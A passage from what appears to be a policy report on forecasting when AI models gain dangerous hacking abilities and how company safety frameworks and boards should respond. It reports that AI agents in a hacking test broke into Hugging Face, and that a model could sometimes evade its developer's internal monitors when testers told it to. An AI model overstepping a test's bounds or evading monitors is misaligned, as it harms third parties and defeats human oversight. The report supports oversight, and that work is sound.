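Partial credit also gives no early signal for a stage that models learn abruptly, because the score for that stage stays at zero until they learn it.

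### Counting very rare successes

If testers can't break a task into stages, they can have the model attempt the whole task many more times, so that the test can detect a smaller success rate. The formula shows how much earlier the warning then comes. The months in the table are again illustrative, and assume a capability threshold of 50 percent success and a constant failure rate.

| Lowest success rate the test detects | Average attempts per success | Lead time, T = 8 | Lead time, T = 4.7 | Lead time, T = 3.6 |
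|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 13.9 months | 8.1 months | 6.2 months |
| 1% | 100 | 21.9 months | 12.8 months | 9.8 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26.5 months | 15.6 months | 11.9 months |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29.9 months | 17.5 months | 13.4 months |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 32.4 months | 19.1 months | 14.6 months |

Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds one doubling time of warning, because a 1 percent success rate is the square of a 10 percent one. Each further tenfold increase adds less. At the fastest pace, the first tenfold increase adds 3.6 months, and the next three add 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2 months.

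A hundred attempts look like good value and a hundred thousand look like poor value, at least for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that an attempt at AISI's cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000, so a hundred attempts would cost up to $500,000 and a thousand up to $5 million. Later models are much cheaper to run on such tests. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, though a weaker model that fails slowly might cost more.

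Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method repeats each problem until the model has solved it once or twice, so most of the attempts go to hard problems.

A single success gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If it comes on attempt 1,000, the estimate is 0.1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.0025 and 0.37 percent. This uncertainty changes the lead time only modestly, because the formula takes the logarithm twice. At the fastest pace, the lead time ranges from 11 to 14 months across those rates.

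An average success rate can hide large differences between problems, as two programming problems in Hu and colleagues' tests show. On one, the success rate rose from 0.4 percent in the smallest model to 80 percent in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On the other, the three smallest models never succeeded, the next succeeded 0.06 percent of the time, and the largest reached only 0.8 percent. An ordinary test would probably have recorded zero for all six models on the harder problem, although the success rate grew 13-fold across the three largest.

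Hu and colleagues made their most accurate forecasts by fitting a separate curve to each problem. On the programming test where their forecast came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the actual 5.99 percent, a single curve for the whole set would have predicted 6.55 percent. For a second series of models, trained on a different mixture of data, the separate curves predicted 4.40 percent on the same test, and the actual rate was 4.28 percent. Some problems had too few successes to fit a curve, so they also used the models' loss on the correct answers, which they could measure even when the success rate was zero.

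Their formula has the same form as the one for lead time:

success = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. If developers increase N by the same factor every year, −ln(success) halves at regular intervals, just as in the half-life model. The five tasks on which success grew faster than the formula allowed are therefore tasks on which T would shrink as models grew. If T started at 8 months and each halving took a fifth less time than the one before, the 21.9 months of notice from a 1 percent success rate would fall to about 18.

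Running more attempts would measure the early success rate more precisely, but it would not show that growth will speed up later. It would also not help where the smallest models never succeed.

Lucky answers are another problem at such low rates. In the task of naming films from emojis, some titles were common words, such as "it", that a small model could produce by accident, so the researchers removed 9 of the 50 questions. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time, which makes small improvements hard to distinguish from noise. A testing team that recorded one successful attack in ten thousand attempts would have to check that the success was real and not the result of a fault in the test.

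### Fine-tuning smaller models

Repeated attempts don't help when a model performs no better than guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task, which is called fine-tuning. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in even weaker ones when they used more training examples. They used this shift to predict when a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

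Their method has four steps:

1. Take several checkpoints of a small model, all of which score near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data, from the full set down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to those points and extend it down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

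In the third step, the score stays flat until the loss falls below a value E and then rises in a straight line:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, A is the slope and B is the score from guessing. The curve in the fourth step is

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants (k and α have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas). The flat scores that defeat ordinary extrapolation show only that the loss has not yet fallen to E, while the fine-tuned scores help to show where E lies.

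Snell and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions, using the OpenLLaMA family of open models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction of E as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true value, and all four did. They then removed the more capable checkpoints one by one to see how early a prediction could succeed.

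| Test | How far ahead, in training computation | Months, if computation grows 4-fold a year | Months, if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 3.9 times | 11.8 | 7.1 |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The months are illustrative, and the two growth rates are assumptions. The faster rate can also represent a company that uses better methods to get more from each unit of computation. If tests are three months apart and a response takes four months, the exam forecast leaves 5.6 months at the slower growth rate and less than one month at the faster rate. The forecast for common-sense questions comes too late at both rates.

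These distances are the best the method achieved. On school mathematics, one prediction between two successful ones failed, probably because of noise. Three of the small checkpoints had also begun to improve slightly on that test, although they still scored below 3 percent. If a company's next model used 14 times as much computation as its last, like the largest step in the GPT-3 family, it would exceed the range of all four predictions.

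The margin of 0.1 can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. The method predicted that the ability would appear once the loss fell by another 0.15, which, on that family's scaling law, would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. A loss difference not much larger than the accepted error therefore corresponded to a more than fourfold increase in model size.

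Snell and colleagues put the plausible range for the starting point on APPS at about 250 to 500 billion parameters. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta had not trained a larger model on the same data. But the experiment shows that fine-tuning moves the starting point on a harder task too, which is some reason to think the method could work closer to the frontier.

Fine-tuning a small model many times costs much less than training a large one, and the checkpoints come from a training run that the developer has already paid for. For a dangerous ability, the main cost is likely to be the training data, because somebody has to collect hundreds of worked examples of the task. The result is also a small model deliberately trained to do something harmful. For a biological weapon, a responsible company could probably use only a harmless substitute task.

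The prediction also covers only the point where scores begin to rise, not how fast they rise afterwards. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning brings forward a real change inside the model or reveals an ability it already has. They caution that the method may fail for models with a different design or models that learned from another model's outputs. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills to complete a task such as a long network attack.

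## What each view implies for company rules and boards

Better forecasting methods protect people only if someone is required to run the tests and someone with authority sees the results. AI companies set out these duties in published safety frameworks. The table compares Google's framework of April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The last row covers the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies it.

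| Rules | What triggers a test | Margin below the threshold | Who decides or hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with material gains | Alert thresholds, which Google can move | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of significantly more capable models | No fixed margin | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide, then tell the board and an outside trust |
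| OpenAI | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | No fixed margin, but work on safeguards starts when a crossing looks likely | An internal advisory group recommends and company leaders decide. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Deployment, with lighter tests at chosen points | "Appropriate safety margins", without a figure | The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks |

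### What the frameworks assume about jumps

Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a capability threshold. No practical schedule can provide that notice if a model gains the whole ability between two tests. Under the first version of its framework, the company's fallback was to pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model set off an alert before safeguards were ready.

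Under the 2026 version, Google checks whether a model that has been trained further needs another full assessment. The checks rely partly on general benchmarks, which could miss a narrow jump, as Epoch AI's general index missed GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy. Google may also run a light version of its dangerous-capability tests, but doesn't promise to do so every time.

Google also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what stronger models will need. The alert threshold leaves time for that choice if abilities grow gradually, but if one jumps, the design work starts after the model has crossed the threshold itself. Google DeepMind (2025) does apply some safeguards earlier as part of normal development, so those would already be in place. It is harder to tell whether directors would hear in time. The commentary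 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and says the framework relies too much on internal judgement.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied testing to growth in effective computation, which counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, or to the number of months since the last assessment. Tests tied to effective computation happen more often when progress speeds up. For example, a company that tested after every fourfold increase would test once a year if effective computation grew fourfold a year, and about every seven months if it grew tenfold.

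The current policy relies more on scheduled reports. At METR's latest doubling time, success on a fixed task could rise from 10 to 48 percent in the six months between two risk reports. Anthropic therefore requires an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both rules depend on somebody noticing the improvement. The policy also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but has no separate one for hacking.

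Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a trend. A model can cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles, the automation of research is a plausible major cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index is just short of a doubling, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends from below a doubling to above it. Even with all the data, a board could spend months arguing about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

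OpenAI's framework relies most clearly on foresight. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. If a skill shows no early sign, the forecasters have no reason to order that test. But the framework treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it covers minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

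The EU Code asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A dated forecast would help a board because directors could later compare it with what happened. OpenAI's public summary describes three tiers for hacking, the highest of which matches its "Critical" threshold, but gives no date for reaching it. OpenAI also says there that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

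### How OpenAI came to rate Astra "Critical"

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

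| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| July | OpenAI agents taking a hacking test break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says it will revise its framework |
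| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its August conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A board that saw only the ratings would have seen "High" for every leading model since February and could not have told whether the gap to Critical was closing.

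The scores were not much better for measuring how close the models were to Critical. Sol solved 15 percent of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, but nobody had established what score on that test would count as Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so that test could not measure the full extent of its ability. On another test, ExploitGym, it scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

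OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports demonstrations as well as scores. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. Demonstrations like these are strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but they give a board no advance warning.

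How much notice OpenAI had depends on which result counts as the warning. If it was the first High rating, OpenAI had between five and six months, but that rating was not designed to show how close a model was to Critical, and OpenAI could not have used it to predict a date. If it was the August result, OpenAI had 27 days between the announcement and the release. However, its framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, and OpenAI may have had no notice of when those were needed, because Astra might already have crossed the threshold by the time the tests indicated a problem.

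The short notice doesn't show that the ability jumped, because smooth growth at the fastest measured rate could have been just as quick. Scores from earlier points in Astra's training might show whether partial ability came first, but OpenAI has not published them.

OpenAI's written rules for Critical models were incomplete. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards. The framework included detailed security controls only for High models. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

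OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at this threshold. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written the missing standards. In its defence, the August finding was provisional and the company was already imposing stricter controls. But a director who had relied on the word "halt" would have expected a broader stop.

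Such a response probably takes longer than four weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company imposed strict controls after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and determined "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have had to begin strengthening its controls in August. It had also been improving its safeguards against misuse with each release since February.

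Speed also doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough. Without the released product's additional safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its limits on hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI did not say in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September when its board committee learned of the result. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the company leaders' decisions. Those powers are of little use if directors hear about a threshold crossing only after the leaders have responded to it.

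### If progress is gradual and measurable

If capabilities improve smoothly, a board can reasonably manage the risk by following trends. It should ask for scores on the longest tasks and on each step, with enough attempts to detect rare successes. It should set the alert threshold according to how many months of warning it needs, because a margin of ten percentage points gives less warning when progress is faster.

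The lead-time formula shows how much a faster response helps. Suppose the company tests every three months, the doubling time is 3.6 months and the capability threshold is 50 percent success. If the company needs four months to respond, the alert has to be set at 7 percent success. If it needs only one month, the alert can be set at 22 percent, or at 36 percent if the company also tests monthly. A test with ten attempts will often miss a 7 percent success rate but will nearly always detect a rate of 36 percent.

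Response time is also easier to control than the pace of AI progress. A company can rehearse its response, time it and make it faster. Boards should be wary of untested estimates of response time, especially if they assume that the staff who would build the safeguards can start at once.

The policy needs a rule for when to stop trusting the trend. Before each release, analysts could give the board a predicted range for the score, and the board could agree to switch to the stricter rules for jumps if the result exceeded it. Switching for one release would do much less harm than discovering two releases later that the trend no longer held, even though a single surprise might be due to chance or to a range that was too narrow.

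### If dangerous abilities can jump

A board that expects jumps needs safeguards in place before evaluations show the first sign of an ability. Designing them is difficult because no model can yet do what they must protect against. The company can still protect the model's weights, isolate its test environments, monitor what agents do and practise shutting them down, since none of these measures requires knowing exactly how a future model would attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is mostly about measures of this kind.

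Tests during training matter more under this view, and their spacing matters too. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and uses computation at a steady rate. If the company tests each time total computation doubles, the last interval covers the second half of the run, or 45 days. If it tests after every 20 percent increase, no interval is longer than 15 days, but the second half requires about four tests instead of one. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt at AISI's cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000. With ten attempts per test, four tests would cost $120,000 to $200,000.

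The company could also limit how much larger each model is than the last. Smaller steps limit how far the first capable model goes beyond the point where the ability appears, and how many other new abilities arrive with it. If the ability arrives all at once, though, smaller steps won't create a model with half of it.

Smaller steps can be expensive. Training separate models with an eighth, a quarter and half of the final model's computation would add 88 percent to the cost of training. Testing checkpoints from a single run is much cheaper, but later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacks, so the limit should also cover reinforcement learning. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and did smaller-scale training and tests first.

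If chance determines whether a model learns the skill, even small steps can't guarantee safety. A board that takes jumps seriously should therefore not relax its safeguards just because the last few models scored zero.

### What each mistake costs

The costs are quite different, because one mistake leaves people exposed to harm and the other usually wastes money and time.

| Policy | If the ability grows gradually | If the ability jumps |
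|---|---|---|
| Start safeguards at an alert threshold | They are ready in time if the company responds fast enough | Work starts after the model has the ability |
| Run safeguards before any sign of the ability | The company pays for months of protection it could have delayed | They already cover the first capable model |
| Limit the size of each training step | Development is slower, with little extra safety | The first capable model is less far beyond the threshold |
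| Hold each release until safeguards are ready | Delays are short, because work started early | Delays are longer, but no unprotected model goes out |

If a board wrongly trusts the trend, a rule against releasing models without safeguards can still prevent much of the possible harm by delaying release until the safeguards are ready. The rule doesn't protect against what happens inside the company before then. With quarterly tests, a model could have a dangerous ability for up to three months before anyone knew. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release.

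A hold on releases is also hardest to keep after a jump, when the delay is longest and competitors may be close behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Whether that is right depends on how close competitors are and how careful they would be. Under the same policy, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if arguments about competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead.

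Preparing for jumps that never come has a more measurable cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent of the computation it monitors. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on that computation, six months of unnecessary monitoring would cost about $100 million. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including work by people defending networks, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities at launch.

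A rough calculation shows when early protection is worth that price. Suppose the next model has a 30 percent chance of gaining a dangerous skill. Suppose also that an unprotected model with the skill has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The expected damage is then $300 million, three times the cost of the monitoring. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 instead, the expected damage falls to $30 million, less than the monitoring costs. The calculation assumes that monitoring would prevent all the damage. Even when monitoring is worth its cost, a company may be reluctant to pay for it because most of the damage would fall on other people.

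False alarms are a risk under either view, since both encourage sensitive tests. Suppose each test consists of ten attempts, a single success sets off the alert, and a fault wrongly records 1 percent of attempts as successes. A company that tests every quarter would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If every false alarm led to a two-week pause like OpenAI's, the company would lose about five days of training a year on average.

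Repeating the test before a long pause would remove many of these false alarms, but not those caused by a fault that also affects the repeat. Having a person check each recorded success would probably help more. Meanwhile, the company can restrict the model's access to networks and tools, which costs less than stopping all training. Further tests confirmed the August alarm about Astra 25 days later.

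### Rules worth having under both views

Several measures are useful whichever view is right. A company that protects its weights and isolates its tests is safer after a jump, and it also needs less warning if progress is gradual. Testing during training gives analysts more data points for estimating a trend and limits how long a sudden ability can go unnoticed. The hold on releases is also useful under either view, because it matters most when warnings fail and has little downside when they work.

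OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, which is also sensible under both views. This practice would be too broad if staff applied it to every untested ability, so a board should ask what test result would rule out a crossing. There may be no such result if every model scores zero or every model scores 100 percent, in which case the company needs a better test before it can lift the restrictions.

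Directors should also have their own rule for when staff must tell them about evaluations. For example, staff could have three days to report the first success on a task that no earlier model had completed, any score outside its forecast range, and any change to a test or threshold, since such changes can distort a trend. Three days is arbitrary, but a rule that only said "promptly" would let the people whose decisions the board is supposed to oversee choose when to report.

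The more expensive measures are best reserved for abilities that seem likely to jump. If the invented company's 52 failed tasks have dozens of unrelated causes, its board could reasonably rely on the trend and an alert threshold, with the hold on releases as a backstop. If 40 of those tasks failed for the same reason, the board should have safeguards running before the next model is trained, even though the score is still 48 percent.
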